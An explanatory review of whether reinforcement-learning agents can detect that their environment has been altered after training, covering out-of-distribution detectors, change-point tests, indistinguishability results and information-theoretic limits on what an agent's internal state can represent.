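# Can a reinforcement-learning agent detect that its world has been subtly altered, without being trained to look for it?

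## What would count as an agent detecting a change in its world?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, to make a series of decisions by rewarding good outcomes. Researchers usually train an agent in one environment, often simulated, and then run it in a world that may differ. For example, a robot's joint may weaken, a sensor may drift out of calibration, or an experimenter may quietly edit the simulator. The question is whether the agent itself detects the change when nobody trained it to look for one.

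Discussions of this question often confuse three claims: that an outside observer can tell the original world from the altered one, that the agent's internal state carries information about the difference, and that the agent uses that information when it acts. Support for the first is easy to mistake for support for the other two, so it helps to define terms before looking at the evidence.

### The agent and its loop

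The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the basic loop, which repeats at each time step. The environment presents a state, the agent selects an action, and the environment responds with a reward (a number) and moves to a new state. The agent's policy is the rule that selects its actions. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total of future rewards.

This picture assumes that the agent sees everything that matters for its choice. Often it does not. A robot's camera does not show the wear in its gears. The field calls this partial observability, and the remedy is memory. Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, defines the history as the full sequence of observations and actions up to the present step, and lets the policy depend on all of it. A history grows without limit, though, so a practical agent keeps a summary. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement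 Learning*, describes the arrangement with two equations, which in slightly simplified notation are:

aₜ = π(zₜ)

zₜ₊₁ = U(zₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁)

Here z is the agent state, π is the policy, a is the action, o is the observation, and U is the rule that updates z with each new observation. In a recurrent neural network, z is a list of activations that the network computes at one step and feeds back to itself at the next. Training changes the network's weights. If training then stops, the weights stay fixed, so any trace that a change in the world leaves inside the agent must be in z.

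In this framework, survival is one way of choosing the reward. Yoshida's agent lives on a 3 × 3 grid with food and poison. Its battery loses one point per step and gains five when the agent eats food. The reward at each step is the logarithm of the probability of being alive at the next step. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the rewards along a run add up to the log-probability of surviving the whole run. With the battery at 60, survival to the next step is certain and the reward is 0. At 30, the survival probability is about 0.41 and the reward is −0.9. Eating poison halves the probability, which lowers the reward by a further 0.69.

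Yoshida's agent learned to keep its battery near 60 and avoid the poison, while an agent acting at random could not last beyond 25 steps. No term in its reward measures whether the world is following its usual rules. An agent trained to survive is still trained on reward, so whatever reward can or cannot teach about a changed world also applies to it.

Other agents also learn a world model, which predicts the next observation or state from the current one and an action. The usual example is DreamerV3, which *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced as a single algorithm that handles over 150 tasks with the same settings. Its internal state has a deterministic recurrent part and a random part made of discrete categories, as *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) explains. From the current state and an action, the model predicts the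 next state, the reward and whether the episode will continue. Other networks reconstruct the observation from the state. The policy then learns from sequences the model generates.

The second training signal matters because it affects what the network encodes. Dreamer must reconstruct what it sees, so all information about the observations has to pass through the hidden state, as *MuDreamer* (2024) notes. If a flickering light never affects the reward, training on reward alone doesn't directly train the network to encode it. A world model also makes it possible to compute a prediction error, the gap between what the model predicted and what then happened. That error could be used to detect a change, but computing it doesn't mean the agent's policy responds to it.

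### A forager and a lamp

One example is a forager on an open grid that must reach food to survive. At each step it observes its position, the food, its energy level and a lamp. The lamp flashes with probability 0.1 per step and has no effect on anything. Each move slips with probability 0.1, leaving the forager where it was. After the forager has trained in this world long enough to feed itself reliably, one of these probabilities changes.

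Alteration A raises the flash rate from 0.1 to 0.3. Alteration B raises the slip rate from 0.1 to 0.3.

The two changes are nominally the same size, but only extra slips can starve the forager. Both changes leave evidence in what the forager observes, although to recognise a slip it has to remember where it was and which way it tried to go, and compare that with where it is now.

### Kinds of alteration

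An alteration is any change to the rules, dynamics or observations of an agent's environment after training. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) make the most basic distinction, between changes to the dynamics and changes to the observations. In simulated robots, they multiplied body masses, rescaled or offset the agent's commands, added noise to its actions and pushed on one body part with a constant force. Each of these changes the effects of the agent's actions, whereas sensor noise only makes its observations less accurate. Alteration B is a change to the dynamics, while Alteration A is closer to a change in observations because it affects what the forager sees but not what its actions do.

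Some alterations make a world inconsistent over time. *WorldAuditBench* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) planted defects in 3D scenes and asked AI agents to find them. In one example, a large boulder stands beside a shoreline, the agent walks away and comes back, and the boulder is gone. Formally, this is also a change to the dynamics. But if the boulder vanishes while out of sight, no single view is wrong and no two consecutive views conflict, so the agent can detect the change only by comparing its two visits. Defects of this kind were the hardest in the benchmark. No model found more than 12.5% of them, even with a hint about the type of defect to look for.

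Alterations also differ in speed. Haider and colleagues introduced theirs abruptly, at a random moment in each episode, whereas real wear tends to be gradual. Gradual change might be harder to detect, and some of their results on sensor faults are consistent with this but don't establish it. They scored their detector by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random altered case above a random normal one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The detector scored at least 0.99 on all seven tasks for Gaussian sensor noise, but as low as 0.57 for sensor drift. However, drift also reduced reward the least, and Haider and colleagues attributed the low scores to the disturbance being minor, so these results don't isolate the effect of speed.

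The size of a change doesn't determine how much it affects reward. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the severe disturbances reduced the policy's reward by only 2%, yet the external detector still reached an AUROC of 0.96. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that an environment could in theory change drastically without affecting the reward at all, but they set such cases aside. Those cases are among the most interesting for the present question, and Alteration A is one of them.

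Whether an alteration is familiar or novel to an agent depends on what varied during its training. Alteration B is novel if the slip rate stayed at 0.1 throughout training, but familiar if each training episode drew a new slip rate between 0 and 0.5. An agent that copes well with a familiar alteration may just be doing what it learned to do. Experiments that train agents on varied worlds and then test them on more of the same variety therefore provide little evidence about how they would respond to something new.

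### Five claims, each stronger than the last

Saying that an agent "detected" an alteration can mean at least five things, which can be ordered from the weakest claim to the strongest. Evidence for a weaker claim does not establish a stronger one.

The weakest claim is that the alteration is *externally detectable*, meaning that an observer outside the agent can tell the altered world from the original, for instance with a statistical test. Whether the observer can do this depends on the data she has. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, study machines in which one component loses strength while the current task doesn't use it. They call such a change dormant when the original and the changed system produce exactly the same distribution of trajectories under the current policy. An engineer can find a dormant fault by activating the component on purpose, but not by watching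 the machine do its usual work, however long she watches. The machine's controller gets no evidence of the fault from that work either.

The next claim is that *evidence reaches the agent's observations*. This is false for dormant changes because the agent never takes the action that would reveal them. It can also be false because the agent lacks the right input. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a driving agent trained in a simulator without emergency vehicles. Its representation of the road has no feature for an ambulance, so it can't tell a road with one from a road without one, and it drives on confidently. Different behaviour could expose the weakened component, but it would not expose the ambulance unless some other feature that the agent does perceive occurs with it.

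Jiang and colleagues measured this step separately from the ones above it. Human raters judged that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had exposed the planted defect in 68.1% of tasks. The agent identified the defect in 62.1% of those tasks, so a good part of the failure came after it had exposed the defect.

A stronger claim is that the information is *decodable* from the agent state. Researchers test this by training a probe, a small classifier or regressor, to read a variable from the agent's activations. Evidence can reach an agent without leaving anything a probe can find. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) trained agents to steer a hidden machine with a handful of states. At each step, one symbol moved the machine to its next state. The agent chose the symbol about half the time, and otherwise it was chosen at random. The agent saw every symbol but never the state, and it earned a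 reward only if the machine finished in an accepting state. In the simplest version, the hidden state was whether the number of 1s so far was even or odd.

The agent's history contained everything needed to work out that state. Yet after training with a weak reinforcement-learning algorithm, a probe for the state was only about one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the more common answer. Five times as much training did not help. When Allchin trained the same kind of recurrent network directly to track the state, it did so perfectly, so a lack of capacity was not the problem. The parity of a string of symbols is not an alteration, but there would be the same gap between what the agent observed and what it tracked if the forager saw every flash of the lamp without counting them.

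Another claim is that the agent *uses* the information, meaning that its actions change when someone removes or edits it. For example, a forager's recurrent activations might drift upwards with recent flashes, so a probe could read the flash rate from them. But if the forager still walks the same path to the same food after someone erases that information, it isn't using the flash rate to choose its actions.

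The evidence is less clear for one of Allchin's tasks, where the probe read the hidden state well but the agent still controlled the machine poorly. Allchin edited the activations along the direction that encoded the state and checked whether the agent's preferred action changed as it should. The edit worked more often than a random edit of the same size in three of five training runs, but no more often in the other two. Allchin rightly does not conclude from poor control alone that a state goes unused. Even a failed edit leaves some doubt, because the network may act on information stored in a form that the edit did not change.

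The top rung separates two ways of using information about a changed world. Suppose the forager keeps an estimate of the slip rate and sets out for food earlier when the estimate is high. If the estimate were deleted, the forager would leave too late, so the information is both decodable and used. But the forager may hold "about 0.3" just as it would have held "about 0.1" in the original world, with nothing to mark the higher figure as strange. This is *parameter tracking*, which means encoding how the world currently behaves without encoding that this departs from the norm. It may be all the forager needs to stay fed.

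A *mismatch representation* is an internal signal that the world departs from what the agent learned. To qualify, the signal must be shared across different kinds of alteration, and the agent must use it. Two cases pull it apart from parameter tracking:

- Take the forager that trained on slip rates between 0 and 0.5, and move it from a rate of 0.1 to a rate of 0.3. Its slip estimate should climb. A mismatch signal should stay flat, because training included worlds like this one.
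- Take the forager that trained with both rates fixed at 0.1, and apply Alteration A. Its slip estimate should stay where it was. A mismatch signal should rise, and the same signal should rise under Alteration B.

The forager would also have to act on the signal. For example, it might stay close to known food whenever the signal is high, no matter which rule has changed, and stop doing so when an experimenter removes the signal.

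An agent's signal should respond to several unrelated alterations before it counts as detecting change, because that would show that it responds to departures from the norm and is more than a reading of one particular quantity. An alarm that responds only to slips is very hard to distinguish from a slip estimate with a threshold on it. In the everyday sense of the word, though, an agent with one alarm for slips and another for lamps should perhaps count as detecting both.

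### Why reward, behaviour and prompted reports are weak evidence

A fall in reward is not enough to place an agent on any of the three upper rungs. Under Alteration B, a forager with no memory, and so no record of the slips, would still lose moves to them, run low on energy and starve more often. It might also behave oddly, because delays would bring it to combinations of position and hunger that it seldom met in training. Steady reward is also inconclusive. The CartPole policy lost almost nothing under severe disturbances, but it may have registered them and compensated, or its ordinary corrections may have been enough.

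In nine of Allchin's tasks, the agent fell visibly short of the best achievable reward. Across those nine, the probe's advantage over always guessing the most common state ranged from 3 to 65 percentage points. Agents whose behavior seemed about equally incompetent therefore differed greatly in what a probe could read from their activations. Determining whether an agent has detected a change requires probes and interventions on the agent state itself.

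Testing whether an agent can report a change on request is useful, but the request itself gives the agent the idea that something will be wrong. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) includes a task in which participants are told that a rule of the environment will change at some point, and must select an "I found the change!" action as soon as they detect it. Such help can greatly improve detection. In a test by Jiang and colleagues on 126 tasks, each with one planted defect, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash found 33.3% of the defects when it had a worked example and a hint about the type of defect. It found 15.9% without either, although it was still instructed to search for an anomaly.

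## When can an outside observer tell that the world has been altered?

Some alterations are undetectable to an outside observer, however much data the observer collects. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) works out which ones. The practical motivation is that developers may want to test an AI agent in a simulated world before they release it. Faithful simulations take a lot of computation, so it helps to know how much a simulator can leave out before an agent could notice. The title refers to a philosophical puzzle about a brain in a vat, which receives from a computer the signals it would normally get from a body.

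### Worlds that no agent could tell apart

The answer depends on what Rosas and colleagues call the *interface*, which gives the probability of every possible sequence of outcomes under every possible sequence of actions. An outcome is everything the agent receives at a given step, including the reward. The interface leaves out the hidden processes that produce those outcomes. If two worlds have the same interface, an agent cannot tell them apart, "irrespectively of how smart or powerful it may be".

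To see why, split the probability of a history into two factors:

P(history) = P(outcomes | actions) × P(actions | what the agent had observed when it chose them)

The interface fixes the first factor and the agent's policy fixes the second. If the same agent is put in two worlds with the same interface, neither factor changes, so each history has the same probability in both worlds. Anything the agent computes from its history, such as its agent state or a guess about which world it is in, therefore has the same distribution in both. A cleverer agent has a different second factor, but that factor is still the same in both worlds. An outside observer who records only the agent's observations and actions can't tell the worlds apart either.

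The limit holds only if the interface includes everything that reaches the agent. Suppose an edited simulator takes longer to compute each step and the agent can read a clock. The clock reading is then one of the outcomes, and the two interfaces differ.

Comparing two worlds over every possible sequence of actions would take forever. Bisimulation avoids this by merging hidden states that behave alike. Two states are equivalent if, for every action, they produce the same outcomes with the same probabilities and lead to the same groups of equivalent states with the same probabilities. Suppose someone adds weather to the forager's simulator, which switches at random between sun and rain but doesn't affect anything the forager observes. Every state now has a sunny and a rainy version. The two versions meet both conditions, so they merge, leaving the original simulator.

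The first condition would fail if rain made the ground slippery, and the second would fail if rain had no immediate effect but spoiled the food a hundred steps later.

Merging equivalent states never changes the interface, so if two simulators reduce to the same model, no agent can tell them apart. But two simulators with the same interface can still reduce to different models, because merging removes only states that behave identically. It doesn't remove a state whose behaviour is a weighted combination of the behaviours of several others.

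Rosas and colleagues also describe a comparison without this gap, which groups histories instead of hidden states. Two histories belong to the same group when they lead to the same predictions for every future sequence of actions. The resulting model is called an ε-transducer, and each interface has exactly one. Two worlds are therefore indistinguishable exactly when their ε-transducers match. For a real robot, this defines indistinguishability more than it provides a way to test for it.

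Both alterations to the forager's world change the interface, since a lamp that flashes at a rate of 0.3 produces different sequences from one that flashes at 0.1. The remaining question is how long an observer needs to watch to tell the difference.

### How fast evidence builds up

Suppose an observer knows that the flash rate is either 0.1 or 0.3 and wants to find out which. At each step she can compare how probable the latest event is under the two rates. A flash is three times as probable in the altered world (0.3 against 0.1). A dark step is about 0.78 times as probable (0.7 against 0.9). Multiplying these ratios over all the steps gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the whole record favours the altered world. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

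flash: ln(0.3 / 0.1) ≈ +1.099

no flash: ln(0.7 / 0.9) ≈ −0.251

In the altered world, 30% of steps bring a flash, so the average gain per step is

0.3 × 1.099 − 0.7 × 0.251 ≈ 0.154

Evidence here is measured in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. An observer who starts at even odds needs ln 20 ≈ 3.0 nats to reach odds of 20 to 1 that the world has been altered, which takes about 20 steps on average if it has. If the world is unchanged, the total falls by about 0.116 nats per step, and she needs about 26 steps to reach odds of 20 to 1 against alteration.

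Alteration B gives exactly the same numbers, with slips in place of flashes, as long as the forager tries to move at every step and the observer knows which way it tried to go. The two alterations are then equally easy to detect from outside, even though only the slips can starve the forager, because detection from outside depends on how probable the events are, not on how much they harm the agent.

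The number of steps needed also depends on the observer's initial odds. If she starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against any alteration, she needs about 9.9 nats of evidence to reach 20 to 1 in favour, which takes roughly 64 steps.

Subtle alterations take far longer to detect. If the flash rate rises only from 0.1 to 0.12, each step provides about 0.0021 nats of evidence, so reaching 20 to 1 odds takes about 1,400 steps. That is about 70 times as long as for the earlier change, which was ten times as large. For small changes, the evidence per step shrinks roughly with the square of the change. Any lasting change in the rate can eventually be detected, but this can easily take longer than an episode or the agent's life.

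Gardille and Ahmad (2023), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via OOD Dynamics Detection in Autonomous Driving System*, found a similar build-up of evidence in a driving simulator. They trained an agent to brake for obstacles, then made the car accelerate 10% harder, which was enough to cause occasional collisions. A separate network predicted the car's next state. Its errors should average zero in the training world, so they used a t-test to check whether the average differed from zero. The test divides the average error by its expected spread, which shrinks with the square root of the number of steps. Detecting a bias half as large therefore takes four times as many steps, in line with the square law above. The test became reliable after about 50 steps, or five seconds of driving, and the method reached an AUROC of 0.82.

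### When the moment of change is unknown

The lamp calculation assumed that the observer started counting when the altered world began. Usually she has already been watching a normal world for some time, and then a simple running total works badly. After 1,000 normal steps, the total would be about −116 nats. If the flash rate then rose to 0.3, the total would take about 760 more steps to return to zero.

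The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, avoids this by never letting the total fall below zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ)

Here ℓₜ is the latest contribution, +1.099 for a flash or −0.251 for a dark step. The test raises an alarm when S passes a chosen threshold. S is usually close to zero when the change comes, however long the world has been normal.

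A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection of a real change. With a threshold of 3, three flashes in a row are enough to set off the alarm, which will sometimes happen in the original world too. With a threshold of 7, the average wait for a false alarm is at least e⁷ (about 1,100) steps, but the average delay after a real change grows to about 45 steps.

These guarantees assume that the observer knows what normal looks like and that normal stays the same from step to step. Both assumptions hold for the lamp, but either could fail for a robot, whose movements may be much harder to predict at some moments than at others.

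### What the observer records and what the agent does

An observer who doesn't know the two rates can still tell the worlds apart if she has logs from both. She trains a classifier to predict which world a log came from and tests it on held-out logs. If it beats chance, the worlds differ in something the logs contain. With equal numbers of logs from each world, the log-odds of a perfect classifier would equal the log-likelihood ratio, so no other method could do better on the same logs.

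A real classifier's failure proves much less, because the classifier may have had too little data. A classifier that succeeds may also have relied on an irrelevant difference between the logs. For example, if all the altered logs come from a later day and each log includes its date, the classifier can score perfectly without learning anything about the alteration.

Whether an outside observer can detect an alteration can depend on what the log contains. If it contains the forager's positions and attempted moves, the observer can see every slip. If it contains only positions, she can't tell whether a forager that stayed put slipped or was resting. If she can open the simulator and read the slip rate, she needs no statistics. An observer who has only the agent's own history is the fair comparison for judging whether the agent *could* have noticed an alteration.

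What an observer can detect also depends on the agent's behaviour. If the forager rests on every other step, evidence about slips arrives half as fast, and reaching 20 to 1 odds takes about 40 steps. Evidence about the lamp arrives at the same rate as before. A forager that never moves produces no evidence about slips, so Alteration B is dormant in Nguyen and Huynh's sense until an observer makes the forager walk. The two interfaces still differ, because an interface covers actions the agent never takes.

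### Detectors that have seen only the normal world

Engineers rarely have logs from the altered world in advance, so most detectors for reinforcement learning train only on normal runs and score each new step by how unusual it is.

Haider and colleagues built a detector from a world model that is separate from the agent and consists of five neural networks. At each step, every network draws 200 guesses at the next state, and the score is the error of the best guess. A high score means that none of the 1,000 guesses came close. When they changed masses or commands by only 1%, the detector's AUROC stayed between 0.47 and 0.58, about the level of chance, and the policies' rewards hardly changed. Under severe disturbances, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.96.

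Knowing the agent's actions helped with detection. On the pole-balancing task, a simpler detector that measured the distance to the nearest normal examples scored 0.49 when it received only states, and 0.65 when it also received the action and the state that followed. The policy was correcting the disturbance well enough to keep the pole in familiar positions, so each state looked normal even though the actions no longer had their usual effects.

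*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compares eight detectors on nine alterations. OOD stands for "out of distribution", meaning unlike the training data. The comparison used one trained policy, which lands a simulated spacecraft in the standard task LunarLander. Each detector learned from 30 normal runs and was then tested on 20 runs of each alteration. The alteration began a third of the way through the run. The detectors received the recorded observations, actions and rewards, but had no access to the simulator. When an engine got stuck, the record listed the policy's command as the action and stored what the engine actually did in the metadata.

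| Alteration | Where it was made | AUROC of the best detector |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise on all readings | Recording | 0.999 |
| Some readings shuffled in time | Recording | 0.999 |
| Readings randomly set to zero | Recording | 0.998 |
| Readings shifted and made more variable | Recording | 0.997 |
| Every movement scaled up | Live simulator | 0.927 |
| Engine repeats an old command | Live simulator | 0.919 |
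| Movements scaled up gradually | Live simulator | 0.869 |
| Readings delayed by up to 10 steps | Recording | 0.697 |
| Movements scaled up only when the main engine fires | Live simulator | 0.636 |

As the middle column shows, for five of the nine alterations Mittag and colleagues let the policy fly a normal spacecraft and edited the recording afterwards. The policy never encountered these alterations, so the near-perfect scores at the top of the table can't be evidence about anything inside the policy.

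Delayed readings are hard to detect because each one is an ordinary reading that arrives at the wrong time. The alteration in the last row leaves most steps unchanged, so a detector has to connect the odd movements with the main engine. Larger alterations are also easier to detect. The world-model detector of Haider and colleagues scored 0.608 when movements were scaled up by 15% and 0.927 when they were more than doubled.

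CUSUM did no better than guessing, with an average AUROC of 0.495. The benchmark's version adds up departures of a general statistic from its normal average, without the true likelihood ratio that was available for the forager. On this task, such statistics tend to change during a run even when nothing is wrong.

Mittag and colleagues measured that tendency in normal runs. They pretended that an alteration had begun a third of the way through each run and checked whether the detectors' scores rose after that point. One detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories diverge, separated the two parts with an AUROC of 0.812, although nothing had been altered. They therefore compared each altered step with the same step of a normal run started from the same random seed. Under this comparison, that detector's average score on the real alterations fell from 0.901 to 0.539. Studies that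 compare "before" with "after" inside a single run may be reporting much of this drift as detection.

A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee a timely alarm. The world-model detector had the best average AUROC, 0.874, but took an average of 272 steps out of a possible 334 to raise an alarm. Its alarm threshold was the highest score it gave any normal step set aside for calibration, and most altered steps scored below it. A detector based on rolling statistics had a slightly lower AUROC, 0.839, but took 49 steps.

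### A detector that runs the world backwards

In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) extended the comparison to fifteen detectors and six environments, with ten separately trained policies in each environment. Their new detector uses two models. One predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the other predicts the current state from the next one. They hoped that a step that is merely hard to predict would be hard in both directions, so that comparing the two models would cancel out the difficulty and leave only what is abnormal.

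The detector computes how much more likely each step is under the forward model than under the backward one. It then measures how far this figure is from its normal value at that point in an episode, and averages the result over the last 20 steps. Its average AUROC was 0.958, against 0.917 for the world-model detector of Haider and colleagues. The gap was largest for the weakest alterations, where it scored 0.923 against 0.827.

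Removing only the backward model made no significant difference to the AUROC and brought alarms about two steps sooner, so Mittag and colleagues recommend the simpler version. The largest gain came from pooling evidence over time, as expected from the likelihood-ratio calculation. In tests at medium strength, averaging over 20 steps added 0.040 to the AUROC, while adjusting for what is normal at each point in an episode added 0.009. Giving the models the agent's action added 0.010 over all strengths.

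The headline figure covers a narrow range of alterations because only four of the nine could be adjusted to a suitable series of strengths in all six environments. Three of those were edits to recordings, and the fourth was the stuck actuator. The new detector scored about 0.68 on delayed readings, which could be tested in only two environments. No detector scored above 0.65 when movements changed only after a particular action in Acrobot, a task with a two-jointed swinging arm.

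Mittag and colleagues report a delay of 11.1 steps, but they set the alarm threshold so that about 5% of normal steps exceed it. A detector that went off at random on 5% of steps would have an average delay of about 20 steps. The comparison is rough, because real false alarms tend to come in clusters with long gaps between them, and CUSUM took 182 steps at the same false-alarm rate. Still, false alarms on one normal step in twenty would make the detector hard to use in practice.

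### The boiling frog experiment

These studies mostly introduced their alterations suddenly. Hong (2026), in the preprint *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, looks at alterations that grow gradually. Hong used PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train policies for four simulated robots from the MuJoCo physics simulator: HalfCheetah, Ant, the two-legged Walker2d and the one-legged Hopper. Hong then trained a separate world model on transitions from the finished policies.

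Each test episode had 300 normal steps followed by up to 700 steps in which the robot's velocity readings drifted from their true values. Three kinds of detector monitored the world model's prediction error. The main one raised an alarm when the smoothed error stayed several standard deviations above its level in the normal steps.

As the drift setting ε increased, the share of episodes with an alarm rose from about 0% to about 100% over a narrow range of ε. Hong calls the midpoint of this rise a detection threshold. For HalfCheetah, the threshold was between 0.0003 and 0.004, depending on how strict the detector was. Making the world model larger or smaller hardly changed the threshold.

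The experiment measures how well an outside monitor detects drift. The PPO policy never receives the world model's predictions or errors, so the robot would move exactly as before if someone deleted the world model. Hong describes this as "self-monitoring" and asks when the agent "wakes up", but that description is wrong for this set-up. Agents that plan with their own world model are a different case.

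The sharp threshold probably depends on the length of the episode as well as on the world model and the detector. In the main experiments the drift is linear, so the error in the readings is ε multiplied by the number of steps since onset, or about 700 times ε by the end of the episode. Hong says that the monitor absorbs drift below the threshold as normal variation. However, that drift is still growing when the episode ends. If the robot ran for twice as long after onset, half the value of ε would produce the same final error.

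Episode length matters even more for Hong's most striking claim, that periodic drift is completely undetectable. Under periodic drift, the error in the readings is ε sin(2π × 0.01t), which rises and falls every 100 steps and never exceeds ε. Hong reports that with ε set to 0.01, linear drift raised the power of the prediction-error signal to 201.6 times its normal level, while under periodic drift the power was 0.8 times normal. But at that setting the linear drift ends at about 7, which is about 700 times the periodic drift's maximum of 0.01.

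Size may not fully explain the difference, though. The strongest periodic drift Hong tried was 0.5. A linear drift with a setting of about 0.0007 reaches that size by the end of an episode, and some detectors caught linear drifts that weak in three of the four robots. So the shape of the drift might also matter, but only a test at equal amplitude could show whether it does.

Hong attributes the blindness to positive and negative deviations cancelling over each cycle. However, the prediction error is squared, so deviations of opposite sign don't cancel. One of the detectors also compares individual errors with the normal range, without averaging over time.

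In Walker2d, detectors raised alarms in 12% to 44% of episodes at the lowest linear setting, which Hong treats as practically no drift. If these alarms were false, they should have been about as common under weak periodic drift, but detection rates under periodic drift were close to zero in every environment. Some of the alarms may have been real detections, since even the lowest linear setting ends with an error of 0.07.

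Hong also tried CUSUM, which gave false alarms more than 95% of the time when there was no drift, and concludes that such tests are fundamentally unsuited to prediction errors. The result shows that CUSUM fails when the normal error level changes during an episode and the test doesn't correct for it. Mittag and colleagues corrected for the normal profile at each step in their own detector, which shortened its delay by about 16 steps.

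The finding about Hopper is better supported. At a drift setting of 0.05, the robot fell on average 25 steps after the drift began, and no detector had raised an alarm. Hopper is unstable and fell in about half of the episodes even with almost no drift, so not every fall is due to the alteration. But the detectors needed about 50 steps of drifting data to respond, and a fall after 25 steps leaves them with too little. A faster test on the same readings might have given a warning in time.

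## Why does an outside observer's success not show that the agent represents the change?

An outside observer can detect a change with very little computation. In *DEEDEE*, Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) describe a detector that computes only an episode's average and its similarity to a summary of the training data. They report that it matches or beats more elaborate detectors with about 600 times less computation. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also reports reliable detection, using a method that treats the observations as a time series and looks for unusual features in it.

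If such simple methods work, it is tempting to conclude that the agent must have noticed too. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The original world and the altered world differ measurably.
2. The agent lives in the altered world, so the difference reaches it.
3. The agent is competent, so it has picked up what its world is like.
4. Therefore, the agent registers the difference.

An outside detector that tells the two worlds apart shows that they differ measurably in the record of events it was given. That record may contain information the agent never receives, and the agent may not retain the evidence it does receive. Even a competent agent may not represent the change, because competence means collecting reward, and the reward may not depend on the difference.

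### From the world to the agent state

Let W denote the world the agent is in (original or altered), H its history and Z its agent state. The mutual information I(W; H) measures how much information the history contains about which world produced it. It is never negative, and it is zero if histories have the same distribution in both worlds. If both worlds are equally likely at the start, it is at most one bit, which is enough to identify the world with certainty.

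The agent computes its state from its history, perhaps with some random numbers unrelated to the world, so the world can influence Z only through H. The data-processing inequality then gives:

0 ≤ I(W; Z) ≤ I(W; H)

To see why, add up what H and Z together reveal about W in two different orders:

I(W; H, Z) = I(W; H) + I(W; Z | H)

I(W; H, Z) = I(W; Z) + I(W; H | Z)

The term I(W; Z | H) is what the agent state would add for someone who already had the full history. This is zero, because the agent state contains nothing about the world that didn't come from the history. It follows that

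I(W; H) = I(W; Z) + I(W; H | Z)

The term I(W; H | Z) is the information about the world that the agent has lost. It can't be negative, so the agent state never holds more information about the world than the history does. But it can be as large as I(W; H), in which case the agent state holds none.

Alteration A, which raises the lamp's flash rate from 0.1 to 0.3, shows how much more an observer can infer from the history than the agent may represent. An observer who counts flashes reaches odds of 20 to 1 in about 20 steps on average. Individual runs vary, so after exactly 20 steps she can name the right world about 88% of the time. At that point, the history provides about 0.59 bits of information about which world the forager is in.

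Now take a forager whose update rule ignores the lamp. Split each observation into the lamp reading and everything else (position, food and energy), and call everything else x. The update is then

zₜ₊₁ = U(zₜ, aₜ, xₜ₊₁)

The forager starts with the same agent state in both worlds. Its action depends only on that state, so the first action has the same distribution in both. The lamp doesn't affect movement, food or energy, so the next x also has the same distribution, and therefore so does the next agent state. The same argument applies at every later step, so I(W; Z) = 0 after any number of steps. No probe of this agent state can score an AUROC above 0.5 in the long run.

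In a real network, the lamp's effect on the activations is unlikely to be exactly zero. Networks start training with random weights, so the lamp changes the activations a little from the beginning, and training on a reward that never depends on the lamp does not push the network to remove this effect. The calculation therefore serves only as a counterexample to the inference, a case where all three premises are true and the conclusion is false. It does not predict that real agents will be blind to irrelevant changes.

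### Where the information can go missing

An observer may have inputs that the agent lacks, as with the driving agent that had no feature for an ambulance. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020) calls a change that never shows up in the agent's observations an imperceptible novelty. Its example is a version of CartPole with an invisible second cart that has no effect on the first. An engineer could see any change to that cart by reading simulator variables that are never part of the agent's observations.

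The better-informed observer can be part of the training program. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated room. Each agent's policy received information only about what was in front of the agent and in its line of sight. During training, a second network, called the critic, estimated future reward using the full state of the environment. Finding the position of a hidden box in the critic's activations would therefore be no evidence that the policy represented it.

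An agent may also receive the evidence but not retain it. For example, if a forager remembers only whether the lamp flashed on the latest step, its agent state holds about 0.05 bits of information about Alteration A. A reader of that state would name the right world 60% of the time, no matter how long the forager had lived.

An agent can be competent without retaining information about its surroundings. *SMACv2* (2022) re-examines the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark in which each agent controls one unit in a small battle. The researchers trained policies that received only the time step and the unit's ID number. On several maps, these policies won as often as policies with the normal observations. Each map always began with the same units in the same places, so a memorised sequence of actions was often good enough. The benchmark also blocks attacks on targets out of range, which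 presumably prevented some mistakes. At any given step, the activations of such a policy are the same whatever the enemy has done, so they hold no information about an alteration to the battlefield, even one that a spectator would spot immediately.

This doesn't show that agents with normal observations ignore them. The same study also predicted trained agents' value estimates from the time step alone, with an error of only 5–10% of the average value for most of the episode. But if a battle unfolds in nearly the same way each time, the time step also predicts what the agents see, so agents that rely on their observations could be just as predictable. On four maps, the policies without observations failed to learn anything good. *SMACv2* adds random teams and starting positions so that memorised sequences stop working.

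*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar case that is closer to the forager. Researchers evolved neural networks to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored what the objects looked like. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could eat correctly by treating each object as the opposite of the last one. If someone had repainted every object, these networks would still have eaten correctly without representing the new colours.

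Shortcuts like these are also a reason not to infer too much from an agent's competence. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, made Atari games easier and found that trained agents' scores dropped sharply, which they attribute to reliance on shortcuts. The agents were skilled at the original games but evidently lacked an understanding that carried over to the easier versions.

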